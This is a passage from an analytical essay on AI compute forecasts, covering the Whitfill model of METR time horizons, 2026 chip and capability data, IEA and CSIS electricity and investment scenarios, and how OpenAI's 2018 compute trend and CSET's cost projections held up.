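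The last row is possible because chip makers pay for research out of their sales. If AI companies stop buying more chips each year, chip makers will have less reason and less money to design better ones, and the 1.4× could fall too. Lower profit margins would provide only a one-time gain. If competition cut the price of a training system by 60%, the same budget would buy 2.5 times as much compute, which would shorten the 23 years by less than three.

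In 2026, spending was still close to the path that leads to $140 billion. Abilene cost about $31 billion, somewhat more than the $25 billion in the calculation. The largest single site planned for 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, would cost about $86 billion at Abilene's price per gigawatt. That is less than $140 billion, which suggests slower growth, though a training run can use several sites.

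A funding slowdown would require slower revenue growth than AI companies have had so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. Growth has since slowed. According to Fortune, OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion through October and November, and Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, though that rate would still more than quadruple revenue in a year. A $140 billion system in 2028 now looks affordable, and funding is more likely to limit compute growth around 2030.

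### How METR measures time horizons

Neither scenario so far includes a measure of what AI can do. Whitfill and colleagues used the time horizon, a measure developed by METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs for it, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes three steps in the calculation:

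1. Researchers record how long human experts take to complete each of many tasks, from a few seconds to several hours or more.
2. They estimate how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises.
3. They find the human time at which that chance is 50%.

A time horizon of two hours doesn't mean the model works for two hours. It may finish in minutes or fail immediately. The 80% time horizon, the length of task the model completes four times out of five, is always shorter.

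From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon of any model doubled about every seven months (3.3× a year). METR measured these horizons mostly on software tasks.

### Why time horizons follow compute in the Whitfill model

In the Whitfill model, an AI system's time horizon depends only on effective compute, so if algorithms become twice as efficient, a developer can reach the same time horizon with half the training compute.

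Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which need compute. Ideas also get harder to find, so a fixed amount of experimental compute produces less and less progress. If experimental compute grows quickly, algorithms improve quickly until the remaining ideas are hard enough to slow progress. After some months, algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute.

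Training and experiments both draw on a company's research compute. If each keeps the same share, both grow at the same rate as the total, and effective compute grows in proportion. The last step uses history. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at constant rates between about 2018 and 2025. This is possible in the model only if a 1% increase in effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage. So:

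*growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of research compute*

Here γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute, and r is the rate of algorithmic progress per unit of growth in experimental compute. Growth rates are logarithmic, so halving a growth rate of 4× a year gives 2× a year, because 2 × 2 = 4.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for r at OpenAI. Together these make the time horizon grow at 0.89 times the rate of compute:

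| Growth in research compute per year | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 1.4× (flat budgets) | 28 months |
| 2× | 14 months |
| 4× | 7 months |
| 6× | 5 months |
| 14× | 3.6 months |

The third row matches the trend up to 2025. This mildly supports the model, because the two estimates didn't come from that trend. Whitfill and colleagues used the historical ratio between the two growth rates for their own forecast.

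### The evidence from two model families

The formula holds only if γ stays constant as compute rises. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes that share the same algorithms but differ in compute. They measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other time horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

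Whitfill and colleagues fitted lines with the same slope to all 30 data points and let each combination of family and benchmark start at its own level. The common slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The largest models did slightly worse than the lines predicted, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of data to parameters differed between sizes. The researchers therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that a well-balanced run would need for the same training result, which raised the R² to 0.949.

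They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive, which seems right. The data span about four orders of magnitude of compute but come from only two model families. Both date from 2024, before developers put much compute into training models to reason step by step, so the test provides little evidence about the kind of training behind most of the recent gains.

After the adjustment, the points still bend slightly, and a curve on which γ falls as compute rises fits them better, with an R² of 0.972. On this curve, each further gain in time horizon needs more compute than the last, so a slowdown in compute growth causes longer delays. The delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

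The model also estimates that algorithms have been improving by about 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9× to 37×. This agrees with earlier research, but the interval is so wide that the agreement is only weak evidence for the estimate.

### A four-year delay, and a seven-year one

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, as The Information reported it in September 2025. They assumed that computing speed per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. In this forecast, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until 2028 and more slowly after that.

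If compute growth slows, an AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer at 80% reliability because, when the slowdown begins, the 80% time horizon is further from one month. For example, if the growth rate halves in 2028, a milestone due in 2030 slips to 2032, while one due in 2034 slips to 2040.

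The size of the delay therefore depends heavily on the starting point. If AI is already ahead of the old trend when the slowdown begins, the nearer milestones are delayed little or not at all. The forecast also depends on a spending plan that OpenAI has since revised several times. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario "primarily illustrative" and published a web app where users can enter their own compute path.

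Another assumption is that training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute. A company that uses a tenth of its research compute for training can double its training compute by cutting its compute for experiments by a ninth. That would lengthen time horizons for a while without any new chips, so a slowdown in total compute might not show up in new models immediately.

### The assumption that AI doesn't speed up its own research

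In the Whitfill model, how fast algorithms improve depends only on compute for experiments, not on researchers' work. This rules out a software-only singularity, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit the model to the time before any such loop begins.

An appendix adds human researchers to the formula, using the 1.6× a year at which their number at OpenAI had been growing. This barely changes the main result: halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The result changes much more if AI adds to the researchers' work. If compute grew only 2× a year but AI made effective research labour grow tenfold each year, the formula gives a time horizon that doubles about every eight months. That is slightly faster than with compute growing 4× a year and only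 human researchers.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) inferred a roughly tenfold increase in labour from METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress had about doubled. Growth in training compute also contributes to progress, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total rate. If labour and experimental compute matter about equally, labour has to increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raised the estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a figure of around twelve.

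These estimates are fragile. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's range for the acceleration as about 1.3× to 3×, and squaring the result makes the uncertainty much larger. At 1.3×, the gain in labour would be small. If Tadepalli is right that extra research compute explains more than half of the acceleration, the evidence would also be closer to the Whitfill model.

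Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, since more labour has already brought faster progress. A bottleneck could still appear later, when AI can generate far more ideas than a company has chips to test, and Davidson considers this version the most plausible. In that case, the Whitfill model would be wrong about 2026 but might be right about the 2030s.

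### Computing capacity in 2026

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. This slowdown is real, but it is poor evidence for either of the causes described above. The 2023 rate was a surge, because Nvidia was starting to sell the H100 in large numbers just as ChatGPT had created enormous demand. Growth has been fairly steady since then. It may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Buyers may also have been between two generations of chips, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July.

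The 2.5× figure is the annual growth in new capacity. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the total stock had grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the stock's growth will fall toward the same rate. It was already down to 2.6× in the latest year.

The same chips can also become more useful. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6×. Newer chips are better suited to running agents than their peak speed suggests, so a company that uses agents as researchers gains more research labour than its number of H100-equivalents indicates.

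Growth in the largest known training run has slowed. Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database, reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated training compute, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is less than twice the estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released fourteen months earlier, and implies growth of about 1.7× a year, compared with the long-term trend of 5×. Larger runs may well exist, because about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest ones. But if Astra's run is close to the largest, the leading companies have used most of their new chips for something other than a bigger final training run.

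### Time horizons in 2026

By contrast, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

This is consistent with the claim that slower compute growth would slow AI, because the leading companies' compute had not slowed. The 2.5× figure covers chip purchases worldwide, while the Whitfill model uses one company's research compute. OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing 4× a year, and its computing power about 6× a year, because computing is also getting cheaper. If research kept its share of compute, the model would give a doubling time of five to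 seven months.

The remaining gap is a problem for the model because a doubling time of 3.6 months would require research compute to grow about 14× a year, and no leading company is known to have grown that fast. Delayed effects of the 2023 surge don't explain the gap well either. New models depend on chips bought a year or more earlier and on experiments from before that, so some of the surge's effect might have arrived late, but time horizons grew fastest in 2026, three years after the surge.

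Measurement error could explain part of it. In January, METR said the trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and that of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only 5 had measured human times and the rest had estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added longer tasks because the models had nearly exhausted the old ones, so the earlier and later figures come from different tests.

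Even so, the 27-hour figure would have to be almost four times too high for the old doubling time of seven months to still hold. At that pace, a time horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have grown to about seven hours by November 2026.

A likelier explanation is that developers moved compute into reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check automatically, the same kind of tasks that METR's time horizon relies on. An Epoch AI analysis found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Some of this gain may be temporary. While reinforcement learning uses little compute, a company can increase it many times over by moving chips from other work. Once it takes up a large part of the compute budget, it can grow only as fast as that budget.

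The models did much worse on work that is hard to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's time horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the growth rate, but Naam found that OpenAI's internal time horizon had also grown much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short period, but if the slower growth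 continues, the 3.6-month doubling time will describe progress on tests much better than progress on real work.

For the Whitfill forecast, timing matters as much as the growth rate. A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. Models would reach that length around September 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or around mid-2028 at the old rate of seven months. Either way, they would reach it before a compute slowdown in 2028 could delay it much, rather than in 2033. Month-long tasks at 80% reliability are further away, so a slowdown could still postpone them by years.

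## Scenarios built from electricity demand and past technology adoption

The scenarios described so far start from training runs, chip supply or companies' plans. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises 32 member governments on energy, starts from the servers in every kind of data centre and works out how much electricity they use. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, asks how long the current boom in AI investment would last if it resembled an earlier one. Both give figures for 2030, but in different units and for different sets of machines.

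### How the IEA turns servers into electricity use

The main input in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of its April 2025 report *Energy and AI*, is the number of servers that the industry expects to ship. Market research firms project shipments about five years ahead. Adding each year's shipments and removing worn-out servers gives the stock in use. An annex to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), which updates the earlier report, gives the formula for the average power of one server:

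*average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power*

Utilisation here means the share of time a server is busy, not the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. Suppose a server draws 10 kW when busy and 2 kW when idle, and is busy 60% of the time. Its average power is 2 + 0.6 × (10 − 2) = 6.8 kW. If it were busy only 30% of the time, it would average 4.4 kW, so halving its busy time cuts electricity use by only about a third.

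The IEA does the same for storage and network equipment, then multiplies the total by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment. In 2025, PUE was 1.13 for the huge sites run by companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.89 for companies' own server rooms. Moving the same servers from a company's server room to a huge site would therefore cut their total electricity use by about 40%.

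The IEA relies on server shipments because lists of planned projects are a poor guide to future demand. In Texas, large users waiting for a grid connection, most of them data centres, had requested about 63 GW in December 2024 and over 230 GW by January 2026. The Texas grid's record peak demand is 85 GW. Developers won't build most of the requested capacity, but they eventually switch on most of the servers they buy. The drawback is that any errors in the shipment forecasts carry over into the IEA's result. The IEA calls its figures for 2035 exploratory.

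### Four cases and what changed in 2026

The 2025 report has four cases. In the Base Case, data centres' electricity use rises from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030, or about 15% a year. Servers with AI chips account for almost half of the increase. Their electricity use grows 30% a year, compared with 9% for conventional servers.

In the Lift-Off Case, people adopt AI faster and the industry overcomes shortages of chips, electrical equipment and grid connections. The High Efficiency Case has the same demand for AI and other digital services as the Base Case, but better software, hardware and buildings reduce the electricity needed. The Headwinds Case combines slower adoption with disappointing revenue, local bottlenecks and tight supply chains.

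| Case | 2030, updated in 2026 | 2035, as published in 2025 | 2035, updated in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,008 TWh | over 1,700 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
| Base | 945 TWh | about 1,200 TWh | 1,193 TWh |
| High Efficiency | 868 TWh | about 970 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
| Headwinds | 833 TWh | about 700 TWh | 942 TWh |

Electricity use grew 17% in 2025, to 485 TWh, in line with the IEA's Base Case, and the IEA left that case's projection for 2030 almost unchanged. It revised the higher and lower cases much more. In the 2025 version of Lift-Off, electricity use tripled by 2030, to about 1,250 TWh. In the update, it reaches 1,008 TWh, a fifth less and only 7% above the Base Case.

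The IEA lowered Lift-Off mainly because of physical shortages. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while inventories fell from almost four months' supply to three weeks'. A new memory factory takes about two years to start production. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that memory makers can supply enough memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027.

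At the other end, the IEA describes the Headwinds Case as largely unchanged, but its figure for 2035 rose by about a third, from 700 to 942 TWh. The IEA attributes the increase to strong near-term investment and the spread of AI agents, which use far more electricity than simple chatbots. As a result, the four cases for 2030 now lie within about 20% of each other. This range is very narrow given how uncertain the other forecasters are about AI's future. Epoch AI's scenarios for investment in the largest training run, for example, differ by a factor of 33.

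The *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA's main annual report, raised the central figure slightly in November 2026. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports roughly 1,000 TWh by 2030 in the Stated Policies Scenario, which is based on policies governments have adopted or announced. That is about what the IEA projected for Lift-Off in the spring. Some of the difference may be rounding, but the revision is toward the high case.

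Even data centres' current electricity use is uncertain. The International Data Center Authority estimates that they draw 67.7 GW, according to eTrade for all. That is 593 TWh a year, over a fifth more than the IEA's 485 TWh for 2025. Part of the gap may arise because the estimates cover different periods, as another year of 17% growth would bring the IEA's figure to 567 TWh.

### A base case that resembles a conservative scenario

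The IEA projects that AI-focused data centres, which have large numbers of servers with AI chips, will use 465 TWh in 2030, slightly more than triple their 2025 use. This implies that they used about 150 TWh in 2025 and that their use will grow by about 25% a year. Their use grew by 50% in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, it would exceed 1,100 TWh in 2030, more than the IEA projects for all data centres together.

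In the IEA's Base Case, companies will be adding about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030, or 22 to 27 GW with cooling and other overheads. Companies probably added 16 to 25 GW of AI capacity in 2026, so they may already be close to that pace. The Base Case therefore needs little or no further growth in yearly additions.

The IEA also puts the cost of the data centres in the Base Case at $3.9 trillion from 2026 to 2030, an average of $780 billion a year. That is only about 9% more than the $715 billion of capital spending that the largest cloud companies and their newer rivals had announced for 2026. Epoch AI's wider estimate of AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, so on that measure spending would have to fall to match the Base Case average.

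The Base Case could still be right. Spending may well level off once companies can no longer pay for it from their income, and the memory shortage is real. But the scenario assumes that a boom stops accelerating almost immediately, which Epoch AI would call conservative. Readers will misunderstand it if they take "Base" to mean that current AI trends continue.

### Three booms as models for the AI boom

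CSIS's *The AI Power Surge*, written shortly after OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025, projects generative AI in the US. Its three scenarios differ in how long the surge in investment lasts after the release of ChatGPT:

| Model for the boom | Length of the surge | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Second Industrial Revolution, 1870–1914 | Eight or more years | AI transforms production, and investment keeps growing past 2030 |
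| Personal computers | Five years | AI transforms software and media but not the wider economy, and the surge fades after 2028 |
| Dot-com boom | Two years | The surge that began in late 2023 ends around the end of 2025 |

The numbers of years are how long a boom lasts, not how long adoption takes. They are based only loosely on history. The Second Industrial Revolution lasted more than four decades, so it can't justify the choice of eight years. For a projection that ends in 2030, any boom longer than about seven years gives the same result. The aggressive scenario simply continues the recent investment trend, which is how Epoch AI describes its median.

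CSIS takes this scenario seriously because AI companies are raising hundreds of billions of dollars in the expectation of such a transformation. This shows what investors expect, but their expectations can be too high, as they were for the internet in 1999.

The computer analogy is weaker. CSIS argues that a technology with a limited effect on the economy will have a shorter investment boom, but people and companies kept buying more PCs for decades. A five-year surge is a reasonable guess about AI that doesn't depend on the history of computers.

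CSIS based the dot-com scenario on venture capital, and says investors spent most of it between late 1999 and mid-2021, presumably a slip for mid-2001. Venture capitalists can stop investing within months, but data centre owners would find it harder to stop because they have leases, loans and half-finished buildings. CSIS presents the scenario as a robustness check and says most experts would reject it.

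Stock markets cooled at about the time expected in the dot-com scenario. According to the IEA, the market value of the largest cloud companies rose by about $2 trillion between March and October 2025, then stopped growing. Smaller companies that rent out AI chips lost almost all their gains by February 2026. But companies did not cut their spending and planned to increase it by 75% in 2026, so the two-year scenario has not come true.

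### From investment to 84 GW

CSIS used census data to extend the trend in US investment from 2014 to 2024. It then estimated how many H100-equivalent chips the money would buy and how much power they would need. In the aggressive scenario, companies add 3 GW in 2024 and 39 GW in 2030. After allowing for chips that wear out, total capacity grows from 4 GW to 84 GW. Cumulative spending since 2022 reaches $2.35 trillion.

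If yearly additions grow at a steady rate between those two figures, about three fifths of the total comes in 2029 and 2030, so most of the construction would not happen if the boom ended in 2028.

CSIS assumed that the cost of an H100-equivalent falls by 48% a year. It based this on IFP's estimate that AI performance per dollar triples every two years, which works out to only 42%. The more serious problem is that IFP's estimate includes better algorithms, which let a chip do more useful work but don't make it cheaper. CSIS cites a separate Epoch AI estimate that hardware alone gets about 24% cheaper a year. At that rate, the same chip budget would buy only about a tenth as many H100-equivalents in 2030 as it would at 48%.

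The mistake carries over to power. CSIS has the power needed per H100-equivalent fall from 1,400 W to 249 W over the six years, a decline of about 25% a year. Since the cost falls much faster than the power, the chips for one megawatt get cheaper every year:

*yearly change in chip cost per MW = 0.52 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.69*

After six years, those chips would cost about a ninth of their original price. EPRI assumed instead that a dollar buys about the same power capacity each year, and recent prices fit that better. The IEA puts the capital cost of the most advanced AI data centres at $40–50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $2.35 trillion would build only 47 to 59 GW. CSIS checked its calculation against SemiAnalysis data on individual sites, but current data can only test the starting level, not the trend to 2030.

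The total of 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP in this scenario covers the computing power of the whole US industry, for running models as well as training them. An H100 working at its full 16-bit speed for a year performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP, so the total equals a year's work by more than 200 million H100s. The largest training run in Epoch AI's median scenario for 2030 uses about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 3% of the total. Because the chip count includes software gains, the physical number of operations would be much lower than the total.

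To judge whether the US could afford the aggressive scenario, CSIS estimated the yearly cost of owning the data centres, meaning interest and depreciation. This cost rises from $30 billion in 2024 to $430 billion in 2030. CSIS compared this increase with the $2.1 trillion growth it expected in interest and depreciation across all US businesses over the same period, and found the data centre increase large but manageable.

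It also calculated that AI would cover this cost if it made US software engineers 42% more productive, because their wages will exceed $1 trillion by 2030. This calculation tests whether the benefits could be large enough, but not whether AI companies could collect them as revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $105 billion in August 2026, about a quarter of $430 billion.

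### What companies have spent since

Five large technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025, and a slightly wider group plans to spend $715 billion in 2026. The two years total about $1.1 trillion, nearly half of the $2.35 trillion that CSIS expected from 2022 to 2030 in its most aggressive scenario. If annual spending stayed at the 2026 level, the total since the start of 2025 would pass $2.35 trillion before the end of 2028.

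This somewhat overstates the lead, because the companies also build outside the US and spend on things other than AI. If three quarters of the money went to AI data centres in the US, the total would pass $2.35 trillion in late 2029. The five largest companies have committed $3 trillion to future spending, which already exceeds CSIS's total but includes leases of up to 30 years.

Capacity is also ahead of the scenario. Growth at a constant percentage rate from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW in 2030 would bring the US to about 11 GW at the end of 2026. If half of the world's 40–55 GW of AI capacity is in the US, it already has 20 to 28 GW. Reaching 84 GW by 2030 now looks realistic, but the remaining 56 to 64 GW would cost $2.2 to $3.2 trillion at the IEA's prices. CSIS's power figure may turn out about right even though its spending figure was much too low.

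### Comparing terawatt-hours with gigawatts

The 1,000 TWh in the *World Energy Outlook* is an average draw of 114 GW. That looks tiny next to the AI Futures Project's 300 GW for AI alone, but the 300 GW is capacity, and data centres draw less than their capacity most of the time. The IEA estimates that data centres of all kinds draw 48% of their installed capacity on average. RAND assumed 70% for AI servers. At 70%, the 300 GW would use:

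*300 × 0.70 × 8.76 ≈ 1,840 TWh*

The table uses 48% and 70% as the ends of the range, except for the *World Energy Outlook*, where it uses only the IEA's 48%.

| Projection for 2030 | What it covers | Power capacity | Average draw | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, *World Energy Outlook* | All data centres, world | about 240 GW | 114 GW | 1,000 TWh |
| IEA, Base Case | AI-focused data centres, world | 76–111 GW | 53 GW | 465 TWh |
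| CSIS, aggressive scenario | Generative AI, US | 84 GW | 40–59 GW | 350–510 TWh |
| Current trends | AI, world | about 200 GW | 96–140 GW | 840–1,230 TWh |
| AI Futures Project | AI, world | 300 GW | 144–210 GW | 1,260–1,840 TWh |

Comparing the forecasts by capacity closes most of the apparent gap, because the IEA's 1,000 TWh corresponds to about 240 GW rather than 114 GW. But this compares the AI Futures Project's figure for AI with the IEA's figure for all data centres. The IEA's 465 TWh for AI alone corresponds to 111 GW at its average utilisation rate, so the AI Futures Project expects about 2.7 times as much capacity. If AI servers are busier than average, the same electricity use requires less capacity, and the ratio rises to almost four.

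Two further differences in definition narrow the gap. The IEA counts the peak power that servers draw in operation, which is less than the rated power that forecasters use when they start from chips. If actual peaks were 80% of rated power, the 300 GW would become 240 GW. The IEA's figure also covers the whole of 2030. If the 300 GW describes the end of that year and capacity grows by a quarter during it, the average is a tenth lower. Together, the adjustments reduce the 300 GW to about 216 GW, still about twice the IEA's 111 GW.

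The two approaches roughly agree on current electricity use. Chip-based estimates put average AI capacity during 2025 at 17 to 20 GW, which would use between 70 and 125 TWh. The IEA's figure of about 150 TWh is higher, probably because the data centres it counts as AI-focused also contain conventional servers. The approaches disagree about 2030 mainly because their growth rates differ. The IEA expects about 25% a year, while going from 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 300 GW in 2030 would require 58% to 78% a year.

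CSIS's forecast for the US is also higher than the IEA's. The IEA expects all US data centres to add 58 GW of capacity between 2024 and 2030, but generative AI alone adds 80 GW in CSIS's aggressive scenario. CSIS called its result roughly in line with a government laboratory's forecast that all US data centres would need an extra 34 to 92 GW by 2028. That forecast covers more kinds of data centre and ends two years earlier, so the agreement is weak evidence for CSIS's result.

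### Equipment, grids and demand

Reaching 300 GW would require an average of 54 to 68 GW of new AI capacity a year, at least twice what memory makers can supply through 2027. Memory makers are already building new factories, so this limit should loosen before 2030. The IEA expects physical constraints to relax mainly after 2030, which seems late for memory if a new factory takes two years. *Europe 2031* predicts that the shortage of lithography machines will slow growth around the end of the decade. That fits a path between the IEA's projection and the AI Futures Project's, in which yearly additions rise well above 25 GW and then level off.

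Grids are a stronger reason to expect slower growth. The IEA reports waits of two to three years for transformers, around five years for gas turbines, and five to ten years for grid connections in many places. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) describes power grids rather than chips as the real bottleneck in the *World Energy Outlook*. CSIS also identified the grid as the bottleneck, noting that new US power plants had typically waited more than five years for a connection. But it calculated its 84 GW estimate from investment and did not lower it to what utilities could connect.

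Developers can avoid the wait by generating their own power, as xAI did in Memphis, but the IEA doubts this will work on a large scale. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden swings in demand, so its owner must install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site uses. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030. If those figures are for generator capacity, the generators could supply only 9 to 21 GW of demand.

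Buyers of on-site generators also compete with utilities for turbines. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the IEA expects gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for US data centres in 2030, so a turbine shortage would slow grid-connected sites too.

Projects already under way still make the IEA's AI projection look low. Morales reports that the *World Energy Outlook* lists 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of about 50 GW. Running at 48% to 70% of capacity, they would use 210 to 310 TWh a year. The Base Case projects only about 315 TWh of growth from AI-focused data centres by 2030, so these 93 sites could account for most of that growth. Some are probably already running, and others will be late, but smaller sites and unannounced projects would add to the total.

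Demand for AI is the hardest part to predict. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while newer uses such as agents and video can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text question. If energy per unit of AI work falls tenfold, electricity use grows by 50% when the amount of work rises fifteenfold and doubles when it rises twentyfold. A forecaster who started from AI use would have to estimate both the fall in energy per unit and the growth in work accurately, which is a good reason to count servers instead.

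Counting servers doesn't remove the uncertainty, because manufacturers decide how many to build by guessing what customers will want. The High Efficiency Case lowers electricity use in 2030 by only 8% compared with the Base Case. Efficiency and use are both changing so quickly that the true uncertainty must be much larger.

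## How projections from 2018 to 2022 turned out

Most of the scenarios described so far run to 2030 or later, so readers can check only their first years. They can check more years of older projections. In 2018 OpenAI measured how fast training compute was growing. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra projected what developers would spend on their largest runs, and in 2022 two researchers calculated when OpenAI's trend would become unaffordable.

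### How fifteen systems gave a 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. It plotted fifteen systems that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough published detail for an estimate. The series began with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and ended in late 2017 with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which taught themselves board games. AlphaGo Zero had used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Those two systems alone give almost the same result as the fitted line:

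*61 months ÷ log₂(300,000) ≈ 61 ÷ 18.2 ≈ 3.4 months*

AlexNet took five or six days to train on two gaming graphics cards. Over the next five years, researchers learned to use eight chips at once, then a hundred, then many more. OpenAI named this, along with researchers' willingness to pay for it, as the main cause of the growth in training compute. Much of that growth was a one-time catch-up from a very low start.

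A few extreme systems also made the trend line steeper. DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, used about 200 times less compute than AlexNet and lowered the line's early end, while AlphaGo Zero raised its late end. Individual compute estimates were also rough. The estimate for Google's translation system included a factor of about 32 for training data that OpenAI could only guess at.

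Keeping AlexNet as the start and moving the end to later record-setting models shows how quickly the slope fell:

| Last system | Growth in compute since AlexNet | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 300,000× | 3.4 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 630,000× | 4.8 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 42 million× | 5.0 months |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 1 billion× | 5.1 months |

GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov pointed out in *"AI and Compute" Trend Isn't Predictive of What Is Happening* (2021) that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the trend called for about ten doublings. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that later analysis with more data put the doubling time at about six months. Epoch AI has measured compute growth of 5× a year for frontier language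 models since 2020, which is a doubling time of 5.2 months.

So the error was in the measured trend, or at least in assuming it would last. OpenAI wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth would continue, and claimed only that it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon. It gave no range of outcomes that could be scored against what happened.

OpenAI was less careful about money. It estimated that the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion on hardware each year, and concluded that absolute limits were far away. But if compute grows tenfold a year and chips get 1.4× cheaper each year, a $5 million cluster becomes a $1 trillion one in about six years. Two months after OpenAI published its analysis, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, examined how long such growth could last.

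### What the 2018 trend would have cost

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, put a price on the trend. They wrote for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Their unit was the petaFLOPS-day, about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One of Google's TPU v3 processors, running at its advertised top speed, would take 57 hours to do that much work, and renting it for that long cost about $450. GPT-3 had needed 3,640 of these units:

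*3,640 × $450 ≈ $1.65 million*

By the end of 2021, OpenAI's trend line had reached just over a million petaFLOPS-days, which would cost more than $450 million. If prices stay the same, the cost doubles as fast as the compute:

*months until a given cost = 3.4 × log₂(cost ÷ $450 million)*

This gives the dates that Lohn and Musser published:

| What one training run would cost as much as | Cost | Date |
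|---|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, at the same share of GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | about $26 trillion | June 2026 |

The growth is so steep that errors in the other inputs have little effect on the projected dates. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, the run's cost would overtake US GDP in November 2026 instead of June. If it doubled every two years, that would happen in May 2027. The Apollo figure assumes 2.2% of GDP, but Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts NASA's peak at around 0.8%, or $244 billion today. Using the lower figure moves the date when the run reaches Apollo's level by only three months.

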